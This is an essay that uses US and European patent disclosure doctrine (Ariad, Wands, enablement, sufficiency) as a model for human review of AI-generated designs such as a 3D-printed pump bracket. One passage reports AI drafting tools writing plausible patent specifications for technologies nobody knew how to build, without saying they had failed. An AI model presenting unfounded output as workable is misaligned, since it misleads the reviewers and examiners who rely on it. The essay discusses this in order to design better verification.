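# Patent disclosure rules as a model for making AI-generated designs checkable by human experts

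## What patent law makes inventors disclose, and what a rule for AI designs would need

Patent disclosure rules require inventors to describe their inventions in writing, well enough for other people in the field to make and use them. These rules are among the oldest parts of patent law, and Congress included one in the American statute in 1790. The spread of AI in engineering raises the newer question of whether they could also serve as a safety rule. AI systems now generate chip layouts, molecules, structural parts and control software, and somebody has to decide whether the results are fit to build and use. One option is to borrow the patent standard and prohibit anyone from deploying a design until its makers have provided a description from which a competent outsider could rebuild and check it.

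Here, an AI-produced design is a technical solution whose main features were generated by an AI system. The design file is the documents, data and models that reviewers receive with the design. Legibility is how well an expert can follow the design from that file in order to check it.

Nine of the ten practitioners in regulated industries interviewed for *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) complained that AI-generated design documents lacked transparency. They checked the output by hand, and one participant's team kept the documents from outside stakeholders because "we can't explain them properly". The tools have improved since then, but they have also become faster. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents that propose plant designs faster than anyone can check them.

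### The patent bargain

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In exchange, the owner has to publish how to make and use it. Lawyers call this exchange the patent bargain. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the inventor gets "protection from competitive exploitation" and the public gets new technology brought into the public domain. The U.S. patent statute of 1790 named the intended reader of the disclosure as "a workman or other person skilled in the art". Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal point out in an article on AI inventions that the duty to disclose is now nearly universal, because it is in Article 29 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

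The two parts of a patent that matter here are the specification and the claims. The specification explains the invention, with drawings where needed. The claims are numbered statements at the end that define what competitors may not copy. The inventor of a folding chair might describe one oak chair in a six-page specification and then claim every chair with that kind of hinge. Much patent litigation is about how far the claims extend beyond what the specification describes.

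In the United States, 35 U.S.C. 112(a) (*§ 112. Specification*) requires an inventor to describe the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that the text will "enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it. *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law* (Masur and Ouellette, 2025) describes two separate tests that US courts apply under this provision. A patent fails the enablement test if a skilled reader would need "undue experimentation", meaning more trial and error than is fair to expect, to get the invention working. How much experimentation is allowed depends on the invention and the field. To pass the written description test, the text must also establish that the inventor possessed the invention.

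Europe has a single requirement, sufficiency of disclosure. Under *Article 83 Disclosure of the invention* of the European Patent Convention (EPC), an application must explain the invention in a way that is "sufficiently clear and complete for it to be carried out" by a skilled person. According to *Sufficiency of disclosure*, a chapter of the European Patent Office's case-law book, examiners and judges read the whole application as it stood on the filing date and assume the reader has the field's common general knowledge.

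That reader, the skilled person, is a hypothetical member of the trade who has ordinary ability, knows what everyone in it knows and has no special flair. A specification can leave out what this person already knows, so one for a pump need not explain how to tighten a bolt. But it fails if only its author or a genius could follow it.

### Four questions about one bracket

Suppose a manufacturer needs an aluminium bracket to hold a cooling pump to a steel frame. An engineer gives a design program the bolt positions, the pump's weight and the space available. The program returns a shape with seven slender struts that looks more like coral than a bracket. A reviewer has to decide whether this bracket can go into the machine.

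She may first ask what the part is. A computer model with dimensions and tolerances, plus the name of the alloy, would be enough to answer that and to tell whether the part on her bench matches the one in the file.

She might still be unable to build the bracket properly from the drawing. If it is made on a metal printer, its strength depends on the printing direction and the heat treatment afterwards. Two workshops using the same drawing could make parts of identical shape, with one much weaker than the other.

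Experts also need to check whether the bracket works safely. It has to carry the pump through years of vibration, heat and the occasional loose bolt. Making a perfect copy doesn't show that it can, because the copy will crack at about the same time as the original. Physical calculations and tests on a shaking table can answer much of the question for a bracket, but other designs are harder to check. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) warns that in most applications physics-based checks may be insufficient and that human verification is difficult.

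Last, she may ask why it works. Suppose one of the seven struts carries almost no load. It could be left over from the optimisation, or it could keep the bracket from resonating with the pump. A maintenance engineer who wants to cut it away to make room for a cable needs to know which, and he cannot learn this from a full set of drawings and passed tests for the original.

Patent law deals properly with what an invention is, through the claims and the written description test, and with whether a skilled reader could build it, through enablement. It deals much less with safety. The word "use" in section 112(a) implies that the invention must function to some extent. Section 114 lets the Patent Office require a model, or specimens of a material for inspection or experiment, but does not oblige it to. Neither provision mentions safety. A bracket that holds a pump for a year and then snaps is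 probably still something that somebody can make and use. Inventors also need not know why their inventions work, a rule that Seymore (2019), in *Patenting the Unexplained*, calls a bedrock principle of patent law.

This last omission matters little when reviewers can ask the human engineer, but it matters more with AI. *Academia x Industry* (2026), on chip design, describes how reviewers ordinarily work: they trace the designer's rationale, compare the circuit with known layouts and rely on patterns learned over years. When an AI agent produces a functionally correct design that follows no recognizable pattern, those methods stop working. So the patent standard doesn't require the information that reviewers of AI-produced designs most need. A rule copied word for word from section 112(a) would produce good descriptions of what a design contains and how to build it, but rule-makers would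 have to write the remaining requirements themselves.

### AI as designer and AI as component

Once printed, the bracket is a piece of aluminium with no AI in it, and the program that designed it could be deleted without affecting the part. A pump controller that runs on a neural network is different because the AI ships with the product and continues to control the pump.

Most patent disputes over AI disclosure so far concern AI as a component. In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), summarised by the law firm Finnegan, the applicant claimed a way of training and using machine-learning models to sort users into groups. The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board accepted the disclosure because it gave enough detail on the training data, inputs and outputs for a skilled reader to build the models. The decision is useful for the controller but almost irrelevant to the bracket.

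Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two. Bonadio and colleagues conclude that AI often makes the detailed description required for a patent impossible, because nobody can fully describe the internal logic of many neural networks (the "black box" problem). This is a serious difficulty for the controller but mostly not for the bracket, since a workshop with complete drawings and printing instructions can make the part without knowing anything about the program. For the bracket, the program's opacity matters only when the reviewer asks why the seventh strut is there, or when the patent claims the method of generating brackets rather than a bracket.

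Patent offices and courts in several countries, including the US, the UK and Germany, have refused applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, because an inventor must be a natural person. Designs that people make with AI's help remain patentable in principle, but a design with no human inventor does not qualify for a patent, so nobody has to give the public a specification for it. A safety rule therefore could not rely on patent filings alone, because they would omit the designs with the least human involvement.

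Some products both contain AI and were designed by it, such as a neural-network controller whose architecture another AI system devised. Reviewers would need a file that covers the trained network as well as the device around it.

### Different purposes, different rules

Patent law requires disclosure to spread knowledge and to limit the scope of monopolies. Masur and Ouellette stress the second purpose. The rules stop patentees from claiming what they did not really invent, but patents would be nearly worthless if they covered only the precise thing the inventor made, so the law has to balance these concerns. A pre-deployment rule for AI designs has a simpler aim, to prevent harm, and several features of patent law look odd for that purpose.

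A patent has to be public because the inventor gets exclusive rights in exchange for disclosing the invention to the public. A safety reviewer can read a file in confidence, so adopting the patent standard of clarity would not require a company to publish its designs.

A rule for AI designs would also need different timing. Patent law fixes the disclosure at the filing date so that applicants can't claim an invention first and invent it later. In the US, a drawing submitted after filing cannot make up for a specification that didn't explain how to make and use the invention. A reviewer of the bracket would instead want the file kept open so that the latest fatigue test could be added.

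The most important difference between patent law and a disclosure rule for AI designs is that patents are voluntary. An inventor who dislikes the terms can keep the invention secret and still use it, and Bonadio and colleagues fear that the black-box problem will push AI developers to do that. If disclosure is a condition of deployment, a developer who keeps the design secret cannot deploy it. This makes the rule stronger, but it also makes its mistakes more harmful. A safety reviewer who demands too much may keep a useful drug or a better bridge from existing, whereas a patent examiner who does so deprives the applicant of some exclusivity.

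### Whether anyone already requires this

No law appears to require patent-style disclosure before an AI-produced design is deployed, and no published proposal appears to set out such a rule in full. The closest equivalents come from the boards that license engineers.

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) comes closest to such a rule. An engineer who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", and should ensure that the results can be "fully understood". The first resembles enablement, and the second goes beyond anything in patent law. But only the engineer who signs the design has to understand it, and that engineer keeps the records instead of filing them for approval. It is also unclear what reproducing the output means. An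 engineer can recalculate the stresses in the coral-shaped bracket, but arriving at the same shape by hand is much harder. If the rule requires the engineer to do that, it would exclude many of the designs for which people use AI.

Other bodies focus on checking and record-keeping. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the engineering regulator of Newfoundland and Labrador, requires engineers to verify AI-generated designs independently, keep auditable records of the tools and validation steps, and disclose AI's role where it materially influenced the work. Engineers who ignore the guideline could be disciplined. In 2025, NCEES, the US council of licensing boards, adopted a statement that AI results should be verifiable, with methods, data sources and assumptions documented. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors'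 *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed the statement on to licensees but noted that it was not part of Idaho law.

Engineers disagree about whether they must even mention the AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who sealed AI-generated plans after a cursory review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and were missing safety features. The board faulted the review, but found nothing wrong with using AI in itself and saw no general duty to tell the client about its use. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), writing as head of Florida's engineering board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's work.

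Legislators have made less progress. The California Senate's *SB 1011* (2026) would at first have required a licensed engineer to oversee automated systems in the "engineering decisions" of gas and electric utilities. By late April, the bill instead required the state's utilities commission to set AI standards and utilities to file compliance plans, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) analysis. Its sponsor moved it to the inactive file on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation before a high-risk AI system reaches the market, a duty that *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) traced to Article 11 of the draft law, but this rule covers AI as a component and would not apply to the bracket. Product regulators review many AI-produced designs under their ordinary rules, and the FDA's *Considerations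 for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on AI in drug development, expressly excludes AI used to discover drugs.

In one precedent, described in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine, then sent the file to the China Classification Society, which reviews offshore structures. The file held drawings, the design basis, and calculations of stability, strength and mooring loads. The society's experts sent three rounds of questions, beginning with the overall design rationale, before granting approval in principle. The file described the foundation well and included calculated evidence that it works, but it had little detail on how to build it. It contained no weld maps or lifting plans, and the approval covers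 only the concept. The team could trace every query to the computational step behind the disputed figure, which sped up the answers. Such a record shows where a number came from, but an engineer could have all of it and still not know why the shape is a good one.

Most academic proposals have other goals. Bonadio and colleagues list four remedies to help applicants obtain patents: cryptographic proofs, audited logs, explanation tools, and confidential deposits of data or models. Wang (2025) argues that patent law alone cannot govern AI creativity and wants AI regulation to supplement it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) comes closer to a pre-deployment standard. It proposes that engineers accept AI-made work based on the evidence attached to each contribution, checked against a stated requirement, regardless of how the work was produced. Patent examiners already treat inventions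 this way, applying the same test to the specification whether the invention came from a lucky accident or ten years of research.

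## Describing the design: the written description test

Before anyone can rebuild or test a design, they have to know exactly which design it is. US patent law addresses this with the written description test. The leading case is *Ariad Pharmaceuticals v. Eli Lilly* (2010). The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, heard it as a full court to settle whether the test exists separately from enablement.

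### A patent on a result

Ariad's patent grew out of the discovery of NF-κB, a protein that normally sits inactive in the cell, attached to an inhibitor. When a signal such as a bacterial toxin frees the protein, it moves into the nucleus, binds to DNA and activates genes that help fight infection. Too strong a response does harm, so the inventors reasoned that reducing NF-κB activity could ease the symptoms of certain diseases. They applied for a patent in April 1989.

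Ariad and its co-owners had a patent claiming methods of reducing NF-κB activity in cells, using any substance that would do it. They sued Eli Lilly over two drugs in 2002, on the day the patent issued. A jury found the claims valid and infringed, but the Federal Circuit held them invalid for lack of written description.

The specification proposed three kinds of molecule, none of which the inventors had tried. Specific inhibitors would stop NF-κB from binding to DNA. The only example was the cell's own inhibitor, and the inventors did not disclose the DNA sequence that encodes it until 1991. "Dominantly interfering" molecules would be shortened copies of NF-κB that occupied its binding site without activating the gene. The inventors gave no examples of these, and the idea could work only if two regions of the protein were physically separate, which the specification did not establish. The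 court called this description "a wish, or arguably a plan" for future research.

Decoys came closest to meeting the test. They were short pieces of DNA that NF-κB would bind to instead of its real target, and the inventors listed actual sequences. The court accepted that a skilled reader would know what these molecules were, but found almost nothing in the patent about using them to reduce NF-κB activity. Ariad pointed to a 1990 publication that reported this use, but the judges counted only what the inventors had disclosed by the filing date, a year earlier.

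The court asked whether the disclosure "reasonably conveys" to skilled readers that the inventor had possession of the claimed subject matter when the application was filed. The judges admitted that the word possession "has never been very enlightening" and offered the fuller phrase "possession as shown in the disclosure". An inventor can therefore pass the test without ever having made the invention, if the text identifies it definitely enough, but having a sample in a laboratory freezer is not enough if the specification leaves it out.

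### Naming a result and describing a thing

The court relied heavily on its earlier decision in *University of California v. Eli Lilly* (1997). The university had claimed the DNA that encodes insulin in all vertebrates or all mammals, but had disclosed it for only one species. The court held that the broad wording defined a useful result without defining what achieves it. To describe a class of things, an inventor can disclose a representative number of its members, or identify structural features they share so that a skilled reader could recognise a member. Disclosing only a method for obtaining them is not enough. In a case about interferon, the court held that a method for obtaining DNA molecules did not describe the molecules.

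This mistake is easy to make in generative design, because the work begins with a description of a result. The engineer who wanted the coral-shaped bracket typed in a request that thousands of different shapes could meet. Adding the program's name and settings would give the reviewer a way to generate the bracket, but she would have to run the same version of the same software to see what she was reviewing, and even then she might get a different shape.

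The Federal Circuit allows a patent to describe something by its function instead of its structure where the field has established a correlation between the two. For example, an electronics engineer who reads "10-kilohm resistor, 1% tolerance" knows which parts qualify, although the phrase only states how the part behaves. What counts as established changes over time. In 1997 the court held that the amino acid sequence of a protein did not describe the DNA that encodes it. By 2004 it was treating the step from an amino acid sequence to all the DNA sequences that could encode it as routine.

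With an AI-generated design, the correlation between structure and function may exist only inside the system that produced it. A program may have learned which odd shapes resist vibration, but the reviewer hasn't, so she can't work out the design's shape from the description "a shape that resists vibration". A sensible rule would accept functional descriptions for catalogue parts and require structural descriptions for whatever the AI system designed.

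### Whether the test adds anything to enablement

Judges Rader and Linn dissented. They argued that the statute sets one standard for the whole specification, enablement, and that the Federal Circuit had created the separate written description test in 1997. Until then, they said, courts had used written description only to stop applicants from claiming material they added after filing. Rader pointed out that a competitor who can make an invention can then discover its DNA sequence, or any other property, by examining it. Linn noted that judges weigh much the same factors under both tests, such as the breadth of the claims and the predictability of the field. He could not see why an invention would need more description if the claims clearly recite it and a skilled person can make it. He thought claims that recite only a result would fail enablement anyway.

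The dissenters also had data from Dennis Crouch's study of 2,858 decisions by the Patent Office's appeal board from the first half of 2009. The board decided written description issues in only 4.3% of the cases, and no outcome would have changed if the office had kept only the rule against adding new matter. Judge Gajarsa cited the same study, although he voted with the majority. The study covered only appeals, so it missed applicants who had conceded earlier. But the government had no figure when the judges asked how many applications the office rejects on this ground alone.

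The majority answered that an inventor can enable something without describing it. A chemist who discloses a methyl compound may teach readers enough to make the propyl and butyl versions, which she never mentions. In a 1938 Supreme Court case, the inventor of an engine piston described parts as "extremely rigid" and later tried to claim flexible ones. He lost, and the Court thought it irrelevant whether readers could have made the flexible version.

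The dissenters may well be right that this distinction seldom decides a patent case, but it matters much more in a safety review. If a workshop could make three slightly different brackets from a file, the file enables all three, but the developer may have tested only one of them on the shaking table. Rader's competitor can be satisfied with measuring his own copy, but a reviewer who measures hers still can't tell whether the factory is making that bracket or one of the other two.

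European patent law has no separate written description test. Article 84 of the EPC requires the description to support the claims, Article 123(2) stops applicants from adding matter after filing, and the requirement of sufficient disclosure covers much of the rest. In decision T 1063/06 (2009), an appeal board of the European Patent Office considered claims that, like Ariad's, covered any compound with a stated biological effect. The board objected that skilled readers would need a research programme to find the compounds, and that the applicant was trying to claim future inventions. A rule for AI-generated designs could follow either model. A separate description test is practical because a reviewer can check in an afternoon whether a file identifies one object, well before anyone tries to rebuild it.

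### What the file has to fix

A design file passes the written description test if it contains enough detail for two reviewers, working independently, to pick the same object from a set of similar ones. The table applies this test to the bracket and to a drug molecule.

| What to fix | Pump bracket | Drug molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Full 3D model, including internal cavities | Complete structural formula, including left- or right-handed form |
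| Materials | Alloy, powder grade, printing direction, heat treatment | Salt and crystal form |
| Tolerances | Permitted deviation for each dimension, largest acceptable pore | Minimum purity, limit for each impurity |
| Interfaces | Bolt pattern and tightness, the pump's weight and vibration, the frame | Other ingredients, dose form, route into the body |
| Version | Revision number and a digital fingerprint of the model file | Registry entry and the batches that the developer tested |

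Written descriptions of designs usually take too little care over materials. *Brief of Professors Jonathan Masur and Lisa Ouellette as Amici Curiae* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to clarify how disclosure rules apply to technology that appears after a patent. Masur and Ouellette imagine a patent on a machine with a "metal gear" whose specification covers every known metal. Somebody then invents a new metal, mithril, which is too soft for the usual methods of making gears. Under one line of Federal Circuit cases, the patent still covers mithril gears, although its owner never taught anyone to make them. Under a 2004 decision, the new metal could make the whole patent invalid for lack of written description. Masur and Ouellette would keep the patent valid but prevent its owner from enforcing it against a mithril machine that a skilled person could not have made using the specification and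 knowledge of mithril.

Their compromise suits patents, where the question is who owns the later variant. For safety, it is simpler to ban the word "metal" from the file. If the bracket's file names one alloy and the manufacturer later wants to print it in another, the manufacturer has to submit that as a new version.

The version line also matters more with AI because AI can generate variants so easily. A design program might return two hundred brackets overnight, most of them within a millimetre of each other. In *Ruschig*, a 1967 case, an applicant had disclosed a family of about half a million compounds and later tried to claim one of them, the drug chlorpropamide. The court refused because nothing in the specification singled out that compound. It looked for "blaze marks" pointing to the compound, like the cuts foresters make on trees to mark a trail. Similarly, a developer who hands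 over all two hundred brackets has not identified which one will hold the pump.

### Fluent descriptions of things nobody has made

A file can specify all of these details and still describe something that doesn't exist. The test in *Ariad* was always vulnerable to this because it lets inventors rely on experiments they predicted but never ran. But writing a detailed, plausible specification used to take expertise and time, and it was much easier for people who had done the inventive work. Language models have removed most of that difficulty. Masur and Ouellette warn in their law review article that unresolved gaps in disclosure law will help "nefarious noninventors", some of them using generative AI, get patents without giving the public anything in return.

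In *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025) tested how well AI tools can do this. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the experiment. The team asked two specialised patent-drafting systems, Edge and Vaero, and the general-purpose ChatGPT-4o to write specifications for four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two existed and had probably appeared in the training data. The other two were hypothetical, and nobody knew how to make them work.

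The tools generally described the existing technologies in enough detail for a skilled researcher to replicate them, though with some errors. No tool produced a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, and none indicated that it had failed. They wrote credible specifications that were wrong or speculative. Fang, a former patent examiner, said that the specifications for both groups would often have passed examiners' current scrutiny.

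Four technologies is a small sample, and the tools are from 2024. Today's models would make fewer mistakes and might solve some of the hypothetical problems. But a reviewer who has only the text still can't tell a design that somebody has built and measured from one that a model has merely described well, and the task is harder when there are fewer obvious errors.

In *Warranting Words*, Chin argues that language models can't avoid inventing some facts. He relies on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right. Such a model must produce fictitious statements at a rate that depends on how many facts appeared exactly once in its training data. Chin reports that such facts often make up more than 15% of large biochemistry and materials databases. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because a model that declines to answer or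 looks up the sequence can invent fewer facts. But Chin's remedy doesn't depend on the theorem. He would read "reasonably conveys" in *Ariad* as "reasonably warrants", so that an applicant who discloses an AI-generated sequence or algorithm must attach verifiable evidence that it is real, such as laboratory data or a validated simulation.

Ouellette and colleagues would go further and require inventors to implement at least some version of the invention before filing, or else meet stricter disclosure standards. This proposal has a serious drawback in patent law. Rai's *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* cites evidence that early patents help young firms raise money for further experiments. The objection is weaker when the requirement applies before deployment, since the developer is about to build the design anyway. It is cheap to print one bracket and measure it against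 the model or, for many molecules, to make a few milligrams and confirm the structure.

Very large structures are the exception, because nobody will build one at full size just to complete a file. The floating wind-turbine foundation that the China Classification Society approved in principle, for example, was still a concept. For such designs, the stricter-disclosure option seems right, with scale models or independent calculations replacing the finished object.

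The team's other main proposal is to bring in outside experts, particularly for highly technical inventions. *Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) explains why examiners need the help. When examiners object to a disclosure, it is typically because the applicant has provided no support for part of a claim, whereas scientific peer reviewers routinely find faults in the support itself, such as a flawed method or a bad data analysis. Examiners work under severe time pressure with limited training, and lawsuits rarely correct what they miss. A language model can easily supply some text for every part of a claim, so checking for missing support will catch fewer and fewer problems.

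### Possession when an AI system conceived the design

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. It returns a structural formula and a method of synthesis, and she submits both in a patent application under her own name. If possession means possession as shown in the disclosure, she possesses the molecule, because the text identifies it as precisely as if she had spent ten years finding it herself. But the *Ariad* majority also wanted the specification to show that the inventor "actually invented the invention claimed". Linn objected that this makes no sense if only the document counts. The inconsistency did little harm with human inventors, but here the chemist meets the first standard and not the second.

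Inventorship law doesn't settle the matter. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions and began to treat generative AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment, according to Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* warns that the chemist's patent may still fail. If the AI made a significant contribution, her conception of the molecule may be incomplete or missing, and naming the AI as co-inventor can't correct the error. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think the human's and the machine's contributions are often impossible to separate. They would give inventor status to the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even if the AI supplied the main insight.

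An older patent doctrine is more useful to a safety reviewer. Seymore (2025) explains that an inventor can complete an invention by making it or by filing an adequate description of it, but must also recognise and appreciate what has been made. The chemist could meet that condition without having had the idea, provided she knew which molecule she had and that it blocks the enzyme. She would not need to know why the AI system selected it. *The recognition pathway* identifies this gap as a problem for disclosure when people patent AI-designed gene-editing tools. Patent appeals over machine-learning claims raise a harder version of the problem, which Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026) describes as showing possession of something that even its creators cannot understand.

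Rule-makers could drop the question of who invented an AI-produced design and instead require a named person to confirm that a real example, or at least the complete digital original, matches the file. Someone who had only pasted in a model's output could not honestly confirm this.

The file should also state what the AI system did, and patents are a poor guide for this. Rai looked at 40 companies that rely on AI to discover drugs and found that only four of their 135 patents mentioned using it, according to Duke Law (2025). She suggests that applicants leave this out because they fear losing the patent. A deployment rule would not create that fear by itself, because approval would not depend on who the inventor was. But a company that also wants a patent would still worry about a competitor's lawyers obtaining the file, so it may keep its account of the AI system's role as short as the rule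 allows.

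## Testing whether an expert could rebuild the design: the enablement test

A file can describe every detail of a design's shape and still leave a competent workshop unable to make it. The enablement requirement addresses this problem by requiring a patent to teach skilled people to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. US courts decide whether experimentation is undue by weighing eight factors listed in the Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988). The outcome of that case depended on how to count failures, which anyone who tests an AI-produced design will also have to decide.

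### Four out of nine, or four out of 143

Jack Wands and his co-inventors developed a test for hepatitis B that used antibodies, the proteins the body uses to recognise foreign substances. Their broadest claim covered the test with any antibody that came from a single line of identical cells, belonged to a class called IgM, and bound tightly enough to a protein on the surface of the virus. The Patent Office refused the application because it thought readers could not reliably make such antibodies.

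To make one, a laboratory injects mice with the viral protein, removes their spleens and fuses the antibody-producing cells with cancer cells, which can divide indefinitely. Each successful hybrid, called a hybridoma, grows into a line of cells that all make the same antibody. Most of these antibodies are useless, so laboratories often screen hundreds of lines at a time.

The inventors had tried ten fusions before they filed. The first four produced nothing. The next six all worked and yielded 143 lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the protein. The inventors analyzed nine of these further and froze the rest. Four of the nine met the claim. Three belonged to the wrong class, and nobody precisely measured the binding strength of the last two.

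The Patent Office counted four successes among 143 cell lines, a rate of 2.8%, while Wands counted only the nine lines that had been tested, a rate of 44%. The court sided with Wands. It saw no reason to treat the 134 untested lines as failures, because that would make an inventor look less reliable the more lines he made and saved. It also accepted that the first four fusions had failed because the inventors were still learning the technique. The judges added that an "experiment" in this field is the whole attempt to make an antibody, from immunizing the mouse to the final screening. The inventors had completed this process three times, apparently including an eleventh fusion after filing, and had succeeded each time.

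Judge Newman dissented on this point. She thought four examples too few to support a claim to all such antibodies, and noted that nobody had shown the nine were a random sample. This is a good objection, because the inventors didn't choose at random. They picked a few lines from two of the fusions, and may have picked promising ones. If the nine had been a random sample, the 2.8% figure would be hard to believe, since a random draw of nine from 143 lines with only four good ones would include all four about once in 130,000 tries. Even then, four out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 14% and 79%.

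The majority declined to set a minimum rate. Even 2.8%, it said in a footnote, would not have settled the question.

### What the eight factors would look for in a design file

In its *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), issued that January after the Supreme Court's *Amgen v. Sanofi* decision, the USPTO told examiners to keep applying the Wands factors in every field of technology. The Supreme Court had referred to "reasonable" experimentation without mentioning the factors, but the Federal Circuit has since said it sees no meaningful difference between the two standards.

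The court began with the quantity of experimentation. For an AI-produced design, the best evidence is a log of every attempt to build the finished object, including the failures and their causes. The program's own search doesn't count, even if it tried a million shapes before producing the coral-like pump bracket, because the reader receives the result and doesn't have to repeat it. In *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023), which the guidelines discuss, the court held that a patent required unreasonable experimentation because it disclosed eleven antibodies and left readers to find the others by the inventors' own trial and error. A design file has the same defect if the workshop must run the generator until a good bracket comes out.

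Reviewers should next check the amount of direction the file gives. Wherever a builder has to choose something, such as the order of two steps or the setting of a machine, the file should say what to choose and how to recognise a bad result. A long file does not necessarily give enough direction. In another case from the guidelines, *In re Starrett* (2023), the applicant claimed a system for telepathic communication with 47 "or" clauses, which potentially covered 140 trillion versions. The examiner rejected it for failing to explain how the parts function, and the court agreed.

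As a working example, the reviewer would want at least one object that somebody built from these instructions, with its measurements and the name of the workshop. If a bracket has only been simulated, the file should label the result as a prediction.

The properties a copy has to share with the original depend on the invention. A bracket needs the right shape and strength, and a drug may need the right crystal form as well as the right formula. Written instructions are sometimes not enough to reproduce living cells, so patent law lets inventors deposit samples.

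The state of the prior art determines what the file may leave out. A reviewer would check that a public standard or textbook covers each omitted step. A company's private recipe for heat treatment doesn't count as common knowledge, even if its engineers use it every day. The reviewer would also check that the cited references exist, since language models sometimes invent them.

The sixth factor is the skill of those in the field. The file should state what training, experience and equipment it assumes. Courts and patent judges already do this in some detail. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) cites a drug case in which the skilled person had a doctorate and two years' experience, a master's degree and five years, or a bachelor's degree and seven years.

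Predictability is the factor that causes the most difficulty with AI. Evidence of it would come from comparing what the developer expected earlier designs by the same method to do with what they did when somebody built them.

The last factor is the breadth of the claims, which for a design file means the number of variants the developer wants approved. Breadth matters little for one bracket in one alloy. If the developer wants approval for every bracket the program might generate for pumps under 20 kilograms, the file needs far more instruction, because readers must be able to make all of them.

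### Predictable and unpredictable fields

Courts have traditionally required less disclosure in mechanical and electrical engineering than in chemistry and biology. *Enabling Artificial Intelligence* (Robinson, 2022) explains that readers in a predictable field can fill gaps in the text from general principles. An engineer who knows how a 2-metre steel beam behaves can work out how a 3-metre one will, whereas a chemist who swaps one group of atoms for another may have to make the new molecule to find out what it does. One example may therefore be enough to teach a whole family of beams, while a family of molecules may need dozens.

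The distinction is less reliable in practice. *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?* (Burk and Lemley, 2001) found that the Federal Circuit had almost entirely excused software patents from enablement while holding biotechnology patents to a strict standard. In a 1990 case, the court called turning a complete idea into code "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". Burk and Lemley thought this was unrealistic and suspected that the judges were relying on outdated impressions of both industries. A later study, cited by Robinson, found that courts were more likely to invalidate computer and electronics patents for lack of enablement than patents in older fields such as mechanics and even chemistry.

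Robinson asks whether AI counts as a predictable field. It grew out of mathematics and computer science, two standard examples of predictable fields, but people see its results as unpredictable. In 2019 the Patent Office asked the public how AI applications could satisfy enablement despite that unpredictability. Robinson argued for leaving the test unchanged. Examiners and courts seldom reject patents for lack of enablement, he found little evidence that inventors in AI had more trouble meeting the test than others, and longer disclosures would raise costs without teaching the public much, because hardly anyone reads patents. He also argued that AI's abilities lagged far behind its reputation, a claim that has held up less well than his others.

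Practitioners have become more cautious. JD Supra's *Taking a Cue from the “Unpredictable Arts”* warns applicants that US disclosure standards for AI may become stricter. Baker Botts' *Navigating the New Landscape of AI Patent Protection* reports that enablement requirements for AI patents have already become much stricter, and that the European Patent Office is increasingly demanding.

This debate, too, is mostly about AI as a component. For a design that AI merely produced, the object's own field seems the better starting point, because the bracket is still a mechanical part and the molecule is still a chemical compound even if AI found them. Robinson's conclusion that the test needs no special version for AI holds up well here.

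But the reason for requiring less disclosure in predictable fields may not hold for an AI-produced design. Engineers can fill gaps in a description of an ordinary bracket because they have seen hundreds of them. Their intuition may fail with seven slender struts in an unfamiliar arrangement, even though the physics is the same. Reviewers could easily test this by having independent engineers write down, before anyone loads the part, how stiff they expect it to be and where it will fail first. If their predictions are badly wrong, the design is unpredictable for the people who have to work with it, and its file should meet the stricter standard.

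### Rebuilding the design from the file alone

Patent examiners don't run the experiment that enablement asks about. They presume that the specification is accurate, and according to Robinson, applicants need not prove enablement unless the examiner has a valid reason to doubt it. AI makes that presumption riskier, as the drafting experiment summarised by Stanford Law School showed. A reviewer of a design that is about to go into use can have somebody build it. The procedure might look like this:

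1. The reviewer freezes the file and chooses a team with the skills it assumes. Nobody on the team has worked on the design, and they may not contact the developer or use the system that generated it.
2. Before they start, the reviewer sets a budget of working hours, materials and attempts.
3. The reviewer also decides which properties have to match the original, and how closely.
4. The team builds several copies and records every attempt, including each point at which they had to guess.
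5. A separate laboratory measures all the copies.

The ban on contacting the developer has a rough precedent in Europe. In the EPO's *T 418/89* (1993), the inventors had deposited a cell line to complete their disclosure. The board of appeal found the disclosure insufficient because others could reproduce the invention only after repeated requests to the depositary, and with much more elaborate methods than the depositary had recommended.

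A sensible budget would be what a competent workshop needs to make a conventional part of similar difficulty, plus some margin. *Wands* suggests two refinements. The team should first make a familiar part on the same equipment, so that its beginner's mistakes don't count against the file. The reviewer should also define an attempt in advance and have every copy measured, to avoid a dispute like the one in *Wands* over whether 134 frozen, untested cell lines counted as failures.

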